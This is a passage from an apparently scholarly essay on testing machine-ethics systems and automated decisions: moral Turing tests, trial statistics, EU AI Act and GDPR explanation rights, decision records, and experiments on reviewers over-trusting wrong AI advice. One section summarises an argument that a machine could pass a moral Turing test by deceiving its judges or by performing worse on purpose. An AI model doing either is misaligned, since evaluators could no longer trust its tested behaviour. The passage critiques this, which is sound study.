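Agreement also doesn't show that the ethicists were right. Five people with similar training can make the same mistake, and nobody asked patients or drivers. Anderson and Anderson expected to improve the result by rewording the questions to point more clearly to the ethically relevant features. That might well raise the score, but it wouldn't improve GenEth, and a robot at a bedside has to identify those features itself.

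### The dispute over moral Turing tests

Anderson and Anderson took their inspiration from a 2000 paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser, which discussed a stricter imitation of Turing's idea. In a moral Turing test, judges compare a machine's moral discussion with a person's, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that this is not enough to evaluate an autonomous system. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

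1. A machine passes if judges can't distinguish its moral answers, or its actions, from a person's.
2. It can pass by deception, giving judges whatever they expect from a person.
3. It can pass with inadequate reasoning, because judges see the answer and not the process that will produce the next one.
4. A machine capable of acting better than people would have to act worse in order to pass.
5. Anyone who deploys the machine needs grounds to predict its conduct and to hold somebody accountable for it.
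6. Passing the test doesn't provide those grounds, so it can't justify deployment.

An experiment with ChatGPT supports the fourth step. Participants rated its moral answers above people's. Once told that one answer in each pair came from a computer, they could tell which. The researcher Eyal Aharoni told SciTechDaily that they seemed to recognise the computer's answers because they thought them better. On this account, ChatGPT failed the test because people preferred its answers. The result shows that an answer can seem morally sound without passing as human, though a high rating doesn't make it right. *The Moral Turing Test* (Antipov, 2025) reviews several later versions of the test and also counts imitation among their basic limitations.

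GenEth's test avoids part of this criticism, since GenEth doesn't have to pass for human and anyone can read its principle. The third step still applies to any test that scores only answers. For example, a program that always accepts a patient's refusal will give the same answer as the ethicists in every case where accepting is right.

Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead. Designers would build a system that explicitly represents its norms and how it reasons from them, and then verify that this reasoning reliably determines what the system does. The obvious objection is that verification can't show whether the norms are good. The hospital robot that switches off life support under a harsh utilitarian moral code could pass, because it does what that code requires.

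The reply succeeds, but it doesn't justify the moral Turing test. People have to consider what a norm implies in particular cases to find out whether it is good, and an agreement test like GenEth's is more useful for this than an imitation test. Developers need agreement tests to check the rules and verification to check the program. Neither method covers errors in perception, such as a robot mistaking the television for its user's voice.

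### A sequence of tests for the whole system

Developers have no established test for that. Zhong and colleagues found no standard metric in machine ethics, and many publications included no evaluation, often because the researchers hadn't built enough of the system to test. This was especially common for designs that start from rules. Developers therefore have to assemble a sequence of tests, and it makes sense to start with those that can't hurt anyone. ALMI's repaired fall rule is a useful example. It has the robot call for help after a user falls, unless the user is responsive and refuses.

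People who did not write the program's rules should write new test cases and record the right answers before anyone runs the program. The new questions in GenEth's test are a small example. Software can also generate cases. Akintunde and colleagues have proposed a framework, described by Zhong and colleagues, that generates test cases for ethical decisions and analyses the results. Generated cases are less likely to miss situations the rule-writers overlooked, but somebody still has to judge the answers.

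Testers should write cases in pairs that differ in one morally relevant fact, where the verdict should change with that fact. For example, a robot finds its user on the floor. In one case she says "no, leave me", and in the other she is silent. A robot that always calls for help immediately gets half of these cases right, but never both cases in a pair. Other pairs should differ only in something irrelevant, such as the user's accent, and the verdict should stay the same.

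Two of GenEth's driving questions nearly form a pair that differs in one relevant fact. In both, a bale of hay lies ahead and the driver starts to brake, but in one, a vehicle close behind will hit the car and the driver can't change lanes. Because two facts differ, a tester couldn't tell which one had changed the verdict. Nair and colleagues tested irrelevant differences by rewording their baggage questions. There seems to be no published test set for a robot's moral rules that includes both pairs with a relevant difference and pairs with an irrelevant one.

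**Faulty sensors.** Engineers disconnect, delay or falsify one input at a time and record what the robot does. The humanoid that stayed still when someone disconnected its camera is a real example, but a missing picture is easy for a robot to detect. A harder test for ALMI is to play a television in the room while the user lies silent. None of the care-robot studies described earlier reports a test like this, in which a working sensor could lead the robot to misapply a moral rule.

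**Simulation.** *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a simulated test for robots that pick up objects. To find failures efficiently, it concentrates on conditions near the boundary at which the robot succeeds only half the time. The robot passes only if it meets five thresholds at once:

- It grasps the object in at least 92% of attempts.
- It has no collisions.
- It drops no more than 3% of objects.
- It takes at most 1.1 times as long as a baseline.
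- It misses its grasp at most 1.2 times as often as the baseline.

A robot therefore can't make up for a collision by being fast. All five thresholds are technical, but a care-home version could add moral ones, such as never leaving a fall unanswered and never opening the curtains while the user is undressed. Ethical Smart Grid, a simulator that Zhong and colleagues describe, already includes a moral measure. Developers can test how equally an algorithm distributes comfort among simulated residents who share electricity, although these residents behave only in ways their programmers imagined.

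**Supervised trials with affected people.** Next, the people whom the rules are meant to protect should use the machine while somebody stands by to stop it. No symbolic moral reasoner described so far has completed such a trial. The consequence-engine experiments used robots in place of humans, and by 2017 Arkin's group had not tried its Parkinson's governor with patients. A trial of ALMI would be hard to run ethically because its intended users have cognitive impairments and may not be able to consent. Before such a trial, actors could stage falls to test the robot.

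**Monitoring after release.** None of the robots described earlier is in routine service, so none provides an example of this. Michigan's review of its automated fraud accusations, which found that most were wrong, was a very late form of monitoring. Checking 20 random accusations in the first month would almost certainly have made the problem obvious.

Aviation has a better approach, which is to put new aircraft into service gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains why this makes sense. Tests before certification might include only about 1,000 flights, whereas Airbus's A320 series had already made over 62 million, so the tests can't support a prediction about an aircraft's whole service life. But they only need to support one about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and those months then provide evidence for a larger fleet. A care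 robot could similarly start in one home with a nurse on every shift. The first residents would carry most of the risk, so they should be free to refuse.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that each trial has the same probability p of failure and that the trials are independent. The probability that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a robot failing at exactly that rate would get through it without a failure no more than 5% of the time:

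0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A convenient approximation is that n flawless trials support a failure rate below 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, gives the exact limit as 13.9% after 20 flawless trials and 5.8% after 50. The same formula shows how little some of the perfect scores described earlier establish:

| Flawless result | Trials | Failure rate it can't rule out |
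|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard, safe tasks on a real robot | 10 | 26% |
| RoboGuard, harmful instructions on a real robot | 35 | 8.2% |
| Rehabilitation robot's rules, simulated situations | 750 | 0.4% |
| Needed for one in 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.1% |

Stronger claims about a system's reliability require far more testing. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 flawless runs are enough to show with 90% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 5%. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had a much stricter target of one failure in 10,000 demands. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), 99% confidence in that figure requires between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands.

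Each failure during a test increases the number of trials needed. Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if there are no failures, 4,700 if there is one and 6,300 if there are two. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise finds that, for driverless cars, each additional failure significantly increases the driving needed.

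Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 may be too high. If a care home's robots handle 400 requests a day, that rate means a failure every two or three days. Rarer events take too long to test in real use. If Rosa falls once in ten days, she would have to live with the robot for 82 years to supply 3,000 real falls. This is why developers need simulation and staged falls, and why *Physical AI* asks for exposure counts, which record how often the robot faced the dangerous situation. A year without a missed fall is not evidence that the robot can detect falls if nobody fell that year.

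#### Why moral failures don't fit the formula

The calculation assumes that trials are a random sample of the conditions the machine will meet. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of those conditions. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for AI, limits its guarantee to the conditions tested and leaves fairness to other rules.

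Developers need to measure fairness separately for each group because a robot can perform well on average and still treat one group badly. Suppose that 1% of the 3,000 trials involve people whose speech a stroke has impaired. The robot has passed only 30 trials with them, so its failure rate for this group could still be as high as 9.5%. To make the same claim for them as for everyone else, the developers would need about 3,000 trials with such people alone.

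Independence is an even less realistic assumption. A symbolic reasoner given the same facts a thousand times reaches the same conclusion each time, so the repeats add no information about its rules. ALMI's original fall rule forbade a call whenever the user was unconscious, and tests with only conscious users would not have revealed that fault.

Failures can also cluster in particular people. Suppose 100 residents each take part in 30 trials, and the robot's microphone works for a given resident either in every trial or in none. The test has 3,000 trials but only 100 independent observations. If nothing goes wrong, it supports the claim that the robot fails fewer than about 3% of residents, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would support. The two 2022 papers offer methods for checking how far confidence falls if tests are correlated, but these methods can't make up for residents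 the developers left out of the test.

The formula also counts all failures equally. Opening the curtains on someone in a nightgown may embarrass her, while ignoring an unconscious person may kill her. If both count toward one rate, a good record with curtains can hide failures to help people who have fallen. Weighting the failures doesn't solve this, because enough small successes can still outweigh a death. It's better to set a separate limit for each kind of failure, with stricter limits for more serious ones, and require the robot to meet them all.

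### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act will legally require this kind of testing for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must test a system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose, though the article gives no numbers for these thresholds. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The requirements cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and providers must consider the effect on children and other vulnerable groups.

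As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This was partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on them continues. If a system is lawfully on the market before the date that applies to it, the provider can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change. That gives companies a reason to release systems before they have finished testing them.

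Some symbolic reasoners may fall outside the EU AI Act. Under Recital 12, software that infers from encoded knowledge counts as AI, but systems that only execute rules written by people do not. The Act clearly covers a hybrid that reads applications with a language model, but it may not cover a hand-coded benefits calculator, even though such programs have harmed people on a large scale.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in machines, including robots. The European Commission must add requirements similar to the AI Act's, to apply by 2 August 2028. The July regulation doesn't count functions that only assist the user or add convenience as safety functions. ALMI's fall rule would therefore probably qualify, but the curtain rule probably wouldn't, even though it exists only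 to protect someone's privacy.

Medical devices remain subject to the AI Act, with the 2028 date, and to device law, which requires clinical evidence of safety and performance. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's duties because product law already gives equal protection. Road vehicles have their own approval rules, and only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them directly. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

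Two voluntary standards deal with ethics more directly. BS 8611, published as BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), replaced a 2016 edition and helps designers identify ethical hazards. BSI includes psychological and social hazards among these, so the standard would cover the curtains. IEEE 7000, which IEEE lists as active, describes a process for considering ethical values while designing a system. Its international version, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms. Both standards can help a team decide what to test, but neither sets a passing score, so a company could follow either one and still release a robot that fails often.

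### Who sets the pass mark, and when to cancel

Since Article 9 sets no thresholds, the provider will often choose the metric, set the threshold and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, even though it profits if the system passes. For grave failures, such as not responding to a resident's fall, a regulator should set the threshold and somebody independent should run the test. The people affected should help decide which failures count as grave, because something an engineer considers trivial, such as an open curtain, might be serious to a resident.

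A system shouldn't have to be perfect if the alternative is worse. Suppose night staff in a care home miss one fall in 50 and a robot misses one in 500. The robot fails a limit of one in 1,000, but residents would be safer with it. The comparison has to be with the care they would really get, though, and it should include harms that only the robot causes. If the home dismissed its night staff because it had the robot, residents would also lose the people who notice when the robot is wrong.

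Whoever sets the pass mark should do so before the test and limit the number of attempts. A robot that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. If its developers can run the whole test 20 times and report the best result, that chance rises to 64%. After a repair, the count of successful trials should restart from zero, because the earlier successes came from a different program.

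Developers should end a project if some tests keep failing. For example, the fall rule may depend on telling an unconscious user from one who refuses help. If the robot still can't do this after several redesigns, more trials will only give a more precise estimate of how often it fails. The developers could remove the refusal exception so that the robot always calls, but they would then have to ask users whether they still want the robot. They should also stop if they can gather enough evidence only by putting at risk people who can't consent and whom nobody could rescue in time.

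Other projects should never reach the testing stage. Lawyers had advised against income averaging before the Robodebt scheme began, and debts calculated that way would have been unlawful however well the system performed in tests.

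## What the record of a decision lets a reviewer check

Even a system that passes every test will make some wrong decisions, and a reviewer has to find them one case at a time. The reviewer may be a caseworker, a nurse or an appeal officer. Which errors they can find depends on the decision record, which is the stored facts, rules, inference steps and result that let someone reconstruct one decision.

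### Five outputs from one refused claim

In June 2020 San Diego County told a man who lived alone that it would stop his food assistance because his income was too high. He appealed and lost. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, reproduce much of the hearing decision. The man worked 14 hours a week at $12 an hour and received $900 in unemployment benefits every two weeks. The county multiplied two-week amounts by 2.167 to convert them to monthly amounts.

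A symbolic reasoner that applied the same rules could give a reviewer five things. The most basic is the derivation:

1. His wages are $336 every two weeks, or $728.11 a month.
2. His unemployment benefit is $1,950.30 a month.
3. Unemployment benefit counts as income, so his gross income is $2,678.41.
4. Two limits could apply to a one-person household, $1,354 and $2,082. His income is above both.
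5. A household above the limit is ineligible, unless a member is elderly or disabled. He is neither.
6. He is therefore ineligible.

He can dispute each line. If he had worked only ten hours a week, he would see the mistake in line 1. At the hearing he questioned line 3 because somebody had told him that unemployment benefit wouldn't count. The regulations list it as income. He also said that the benefit might end that month. California's rules require counties to leave out uncertain income, but nothing in the six lines would remind a reader to ask whether the benefit was certain.

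A solver can also find a minimal set of facts and rules that forces the result. It adds the statement that the man is eligible to everything in the record, then searches for a group of statements that contradict each other but would no longer do so if any one were removed. Under the $2,082 limit, the group includes both his incomes but not his address or citizenship. Under the $1,354 limit, it also leaves out his wages, because his unemployment benefit alone is too high. A reviewer with forty facts on file can therefore concentrate on four or five. But there may be several such groups, and if the county has a second, independent ground for refusal, correcting the first won't change the result.

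A reviewer can test a general claim, rather than one person's case, by having a solver look for a counterexample. Suppose the county states in its standard letter that anyone with income above the limit is ineligible. A solver that holds the full regulations would return a case where this is false, such as a disabled woman living alone on $2,678.41, which shows that the letter omits an exception. If nobody has encoded that exception, though, the solver will find no counterexample.

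The fourth output is a change in the facts that would reverse the verdict. The man would have passed the test under the higher limit if his unemployment benefit had been $624 or less every two weeks. If the benefit stopped, his income would be below both limits, so he would know to reapply then. If he gave up his job instead, his income would fall to $1,950.30, which is below one limit and above the other, so a reviewer will want to know which limit applies.

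Finally, some solvers can write out a proof that a second program can check. A solver is a large program and may contain bugs, but a checker can be small because it only has to confirm each step, not find it. In this case it would confirm two multiplications, an addition, a comparison and one use of a rule, which a reviewer could do almost as well with a calculator. Such proofs are more useful when a solver reports that no possible case breaks a rule, since no person could check that by hand.

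| Output | Wrong fact | Wrong rule | Wrong inference | Missing exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Yes, if the reader knows the true fact | Yes, if the reader compares it with the law | Yes, if it is short enough to follow | Only if the reader already knows the exception |
| Smallest set | Narrows down which facts to check | Narrows down which rules to check | No | No |
| Counterexample | No | Yes, if somebody states what the rule should achieve | No | Yes, if somebody has encoded it elsewhere |
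| Change of fact | Identifies decisive facts | Sometimes, if the change is absurd | No | Rarely |
| Checkable proof | No | No | Yes | No |

### How a decision was computed and whether it was right

All of these outputs can accurately describe how a program reached a decision, even when the decision is wrong. The description is accurate if the program used the stated facts and rules in the stated way. The decision is justified only if the facts are true, the rules are in force and apply to this person, and nothing else overrides them. A derivation of a Robodebt debt would have accurately listed income averaging as a step, but the debt would still have been unlawful.

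A reason can also justify a decision without having produced it. Suppose the county's program stopped the man's assistance because it confused him with somebody else, and a clerk then noticed that his income was too high anyway. A letter about his income would justify the decision but give a false account of how it came about. An appeal officer could reasonably uphold the decision while the program went on confusing other people. A reviewer would need the true account to find that fault.

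### The CalFresh study

Under CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, counties must send people a notice that gives the legal basis for a decision, and this is often the only reason anyone outside the agency can see. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla test whether a solver can detect notices whose reasons don't fit the law, regardless of which software or official made the decision.

OpenAI's o1 model translated the state's regulations into logical rules, each with a citation. The researchers chose 50 cases from the state's public register of appeal decisions, ten each on income, residence, citizenship, resources and student status. They didn't have the original files, so they reconstructed each notice and its facts from the hearing decision. The model translated the reason in each notice, and a solver checked whether the reason, the facts, the outcome and the law could all be true together. The solver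 found that they could in the San Diego case.

To create faulty notices, the researchers reversed the outcome of each case but kept the reason, so the man's high income became a reason to approve him. The system classified about 98% of the 100 versions correctly. Its only errors were in student cases, where it got 90% right. It was less precise in naming the provisions involved in each contradiction. Its F1 score, which falls when the expected provision is missing or extra ones appear, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. The expected provision was consistently among those it named, so the income score implies that roughly two-thirds of the provisions named were extra.

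The 98% is weak evidence that the system would catch real mistakes. A county is unlikely to write that it approved someone for earning too much. In the San Diego case, o1 translated the county's reason as "if income exceeds the limit, the applicant is not eligible". That statement alone contradicts an approval, so the solver could have found the fault without the regulations.

Wrongful refusals, which hurt applicants most, are harder to catch this way. The solver tests whether a refusal is *consistent* with the law, which is a weaker test than whether it *follows* from the law. The study's printed rules on income and residence only give grounds for ineligibility, and a refusal can never contradict such a rule. A stricter test would assume the applicant is eligible and check for a contradiction, as in the smallest-set search above. If there is none, the law as encoded doesn't require the refusal.

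Some of the printed rules are also wrong or incomplete. The income rule omits the exception for elderly and disabled people, although the hearing decision mentions it, so a notice that wrongly applied the limit to a disabled woman would pass the check. The student rule should make students ineligible unless they have an exemption, but as printed it states that every student has an exemption and doesn't mention eligibility. Any case about a student without an exemption would contradict it, so a lawful refusal would fail the check. That may be why only student cases produced errors. One model translated both the law and the notices with the same prompt, so the same misreading could appear in both translations and the check would miss it.

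Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla call the system a proof of concept. They acknowledge that they used cases decided under a single provision, that parts of welfare law depend on discretion, and that no agency has tried the system in its daily work. They also write that the system reveals violations in explanations that seem reasonable to human readers, but they did not test whether readers find those explanations reasonable.

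### Records from robots

A benefits agency already keeps a file on each claim, but a robot keeps a record only if its designers provide for one. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what the robot senses and its relevant internal states, so that investigators could work out why an accident happened.

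IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five groups: users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The same robot can therefore score well for its operator and 0 for a passing visitor. For users, level 1 requires little more than a manual. At level 3, a user can ask why the robot has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation.

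Luckcuck and colleagues designed an architecture that would let a reviewer answer similar questions. All the robot's information goes to one unit, which contains the decision-making agent and a component called the Explainer. Other parts may communicate directly, as long as this unit gets the same information at the same time. Otherwise a part could affect the robot's behaviour in ways that aren't recorded.

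One example is a rover that measures radiation at fixed points in a nuclear waste store. On its way from point A to point B, it detects an obstacle and goes to point C instead. When an operator asks why, the Explainer reports the obstacle and the rule against collisions, and it could add the camera image. The image would let the operator see whether the "obstacle" was a shadow, which the derivation can't show because it would look the same either way.

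An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to point X. The Explainer has the agent try the instruction in a dry run, finds what blocks it, and reports that the agent's map places X too close to a drum. This lets an inspector test safety rules before anyone attaches the software to a robot. But the answer is reliable only if the map is accurate, and the inspector learns only about the instructions he tries. Luckcuck and colleagues have not yet built the system. They note that earlier tools for asking such agents "why?" relied on debugging features, so those tools' answers may suit programmers better than operators.

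#### What to log, and what it costs in privacy

To reconstruct a decision, whether by a robot or an agency, a reviewer needs at least the following:

- Every fact the reasoner used, with its time and source, and a note of any fact that was missing. Otherwise "no emergency" looks the same as "no reading from the sensor".
- For facts from a learned model, the original image, sound or document, the model's version, its score and the threshold.
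- The version of the rules in force that day, including their priorities. The CalFresh limits above applied only from October 2019 to September 2020.
- The version of the reasoner, the verdict, what the machine or agency then did, and any change a person made.

The same symbolic reasoner should produce the same derivation again from the recorded facts and rules, so storing every step is convenient but not necessary. A learned model may give a different output the second time, so the record has to include its original output.

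The second item intrudes most on privacy. Suppose that ALMI, the home robot, finds its user on the floor and doesn't call for help. An investigator needs to know whether she refused help or the robot mistook the television for her voice. The stored value "humanAssents = false" is consistent with both. Only an audio recording from her bedroom would settle it, and that would also record her visitors and carers. The care home could also use the recordings to monitor its staff.

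A reasonable compromise is to overwrite sound and images after about an hour, unless a fall, an alarm or a complaint stops the deletion, and to keep the facts, rules and verdicts longer. This works for sudden accidents but badly for slow harms, such as a robot misreading a resident's refusals of medicine for weeks before her daughter notices. The facts are sensitive even without recordings, since "Rosa was confused on Tuesday" is health information.

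### The right to an explanation

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. If a law authorises it, as is usual for benefits, the law must include suitable safeguards. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

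The EU's Court of Justice explained what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit firm then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's account.

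The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A firm has this duty even if its system is complicated. If it believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

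A formal derivation would therefore satisfy the GDPR only if it were short. The six-line derivation about the man in San Diego would probably pass if a European agency sent it. A derivation from France's much longer housing-benefit rules could easily be the kind of step-by-step description that the Court rejected. An agency would do better to send the decisive facts, the rule in plain words and the change that would reverse the decision, and to keep the full derivation for a regulator or court. The regulator or court could then check whether the short explanation matches what the program did, which was the point in dispute in the Austrian case.

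An explanation should include more than the change of fact that would have altered the decision. An Australian who received a Robodebt demand could have been told, truthfully, that she would owe less if her annual income had been lower, without learning anything about the unlawful averaging.

Courts have started to apply the ruling. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, describes four cases before Germany's top civil court about how much the credit bureau SCHUFA must reveal about its scores. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that in October 2026 the court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy and required it to explain how it weighs each type of data. The argument for secrecy is weaker for benefits software, because the rules the software applies are public law.

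#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, the right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system in one of the Act's listed uses. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

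Article 86 of the EU AI Act has gaps for symbolic systems in particular. It doesn't cover a hand-coded benefits calculator if the calculator doesn't count as AI under the Act, though the GDPR may still cover it. The uses covered by Article 86 include eligibility for public benefits but not home robots in general, so the user of a home robot such as ALMI would probably have no claim under it either.

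Article 86 has probably applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, because it isn't in the chapter that the EU postponed to December 2027. But it relies on a category whose rules don't yet apply. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, lists automatic logging among the postponed duties, so until late 2027 the Act won't require the logs that a good explanation would draw on.

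National courts have referred questions about Article 86 to the Court of Justice. One, according to Covington's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), is whether a consumer can demand an explanation or even the algorithm. Another, which EU Law Radar reproduces, is whether it is enough that an expert has verified the result using professional skill and experience. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argued in May that neither case could succeed under Article 86 yet. The question about expert verification matters for symbolic systems because a person may be assured that a result is correct, whether by an expert's approval or by a proof that a second program has checked, without learning why.

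The consumer organisation BEUC wants the GDPR standard for explanations to apply under the AI Act too. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight. A derivation would not be enough for this. In a hybrid system, the derivation begins after a learned model has read the application, so it doesn't show how well that model reads applications from people who write poor German or French. It also can't show whether the caseworker looked at it before signing the decision.

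## Whether the people who must act can find the errors

A decision record only helps if the person reading it has the time to find a mistake and the power to correct it. Four reviewers show how much this varies:

| Reviewer | What they can observe independently | What they may change | What disagreement costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse beside a care robot | The patient, whom she can look at, question and examine | What happens next, because she can stop the robot and act herself | Usually little, unless she is alone with many residents |
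| Caseworker with a queue | The documents on file, and the applicant if there is time to call | The decision in this case, perhaps with a supervisor's approval | Minutes she needs for other cases, and blame if she is wrong |
| Remote operator with seconds to act | Almost nothing beyond what the robot's sensors transmit | The robot's movement, by stopping it or taking control | A halted job if the robot was right |
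| Appeal officer with weeks | New evidence, witnesses and the law itself | One person's decision, but usually not the program | A written justification, and perhaps a further appeal |

The nurse is the best placed of the four to catch a false fact. If the robot mistakes the television for Rosa's voice and records that she has refused help, the nurse can speak to Rosa herself. But the nurse will probably never read the robot's rules, so she is unlikely to notice a missing exception until it hurts somebody. An appeal officer can spend a day comparing a rule with the statute, but the events happened months ago, and he sees only the cases that people appeal. His ruling may also affect only the case before him, as when Australia's government kept averaging incomes after tribunal members had ruled against the practice.

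The caseworker could check both facts and rules if she had time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a US state where experienced staff took under five minutes a case to check income alone, and about seven and a half minutes to check more than income. But however long she had, she could not learn from the file about a job the applicant never mentioned.

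A remote operator sees the scene through the robot's camera, so a faulty image affects both the operator's and the robot's judgment. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that robots should give less detail in an emergency, because a long explanation could use up the time needed to prevent an accident. In three seconds, an operator can look at one image or read one line, but can't follow a derivation.

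### Experiments with wrong advice

The most direct evidence about caseworkers comes from Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*. They gave 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance to 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Ninety-four of the caseworkers also saw a chatbot's suggestions, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

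On the 35 questions where the chatbot sometimes made a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without it got 38% right. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, and a correct one raised it by about 35. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, cutting accuracy by about two-thirds, so caseworkers were abandoning answers they would have got right alone. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). These caseworkers advise applicants on many programmes, so officials who decide food-assistance claims all day might be better at resisting bad advice.

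Experts are better at catching an AI's errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a smaller effect in radiography, where wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

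#### Explanations that made little difference or did harm

In several experiments, explanations failed to reduce over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, and sometimes increased it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions with a language model's answers. People agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 82.8% of those that came with one. In an experiment with 320 people, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that written explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions and left accuracy about the same. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the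 time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Radiologists seemed to benefit more in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors find and correct the model's errors.

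Their figures barely support that conclusion. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the brief output. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases compared with 75%). One analysis that allowed for this still favoured the step-by-step format, but another, limited to cases where every format was equally right or wrong, found no significant effect. The least safe format was a ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification. Radiologists followed the top diagnosis 80% of the time when both it and its explanation were wrong.

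#### Making checks cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice when checking it takes too much effort. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with an AI that sometimes picked the wrong exit. On large mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted fewer wrong answers when the software highlighted the AI's route, because a line that crosses a wall is easy to see. A written list of the same moves ("left, left, up") worked no better than no explanation. Highlighting made no difference on small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves.

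Like the written list, a long derivation contains everything a reader needs to find the error but takes a lot of effort to follow. An argument graph, which shows premises and conclusions as boxes, with lines for support and objection, might be easier. For *Graphionale* (2026), Wang, Ma and colleagues recruited 204 people online and gave them the same reasoning from GPT-5.4 as either text or a graph. Each person answered 15 questions, and the reasoning led to a wrong answer on five of them.

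On verbal logic puzzles, people using the graph followed wrong reasoning less often, by 14.4 percentage points, and corrected it more often, by 12.7 points. The benefit came from the hard questions. On visual pattern puzzles, the graph lowered the rate at which people corrected errors by 23.3 points. In both cases, people were more satisfied with the format they did worse with, so an agency that chose a display by asking its staff could easily pick the wrong one. For a hybrid system, the results suggest showing the rules as a graph but giving the reviewer the original image to check any fact that came from a camera.

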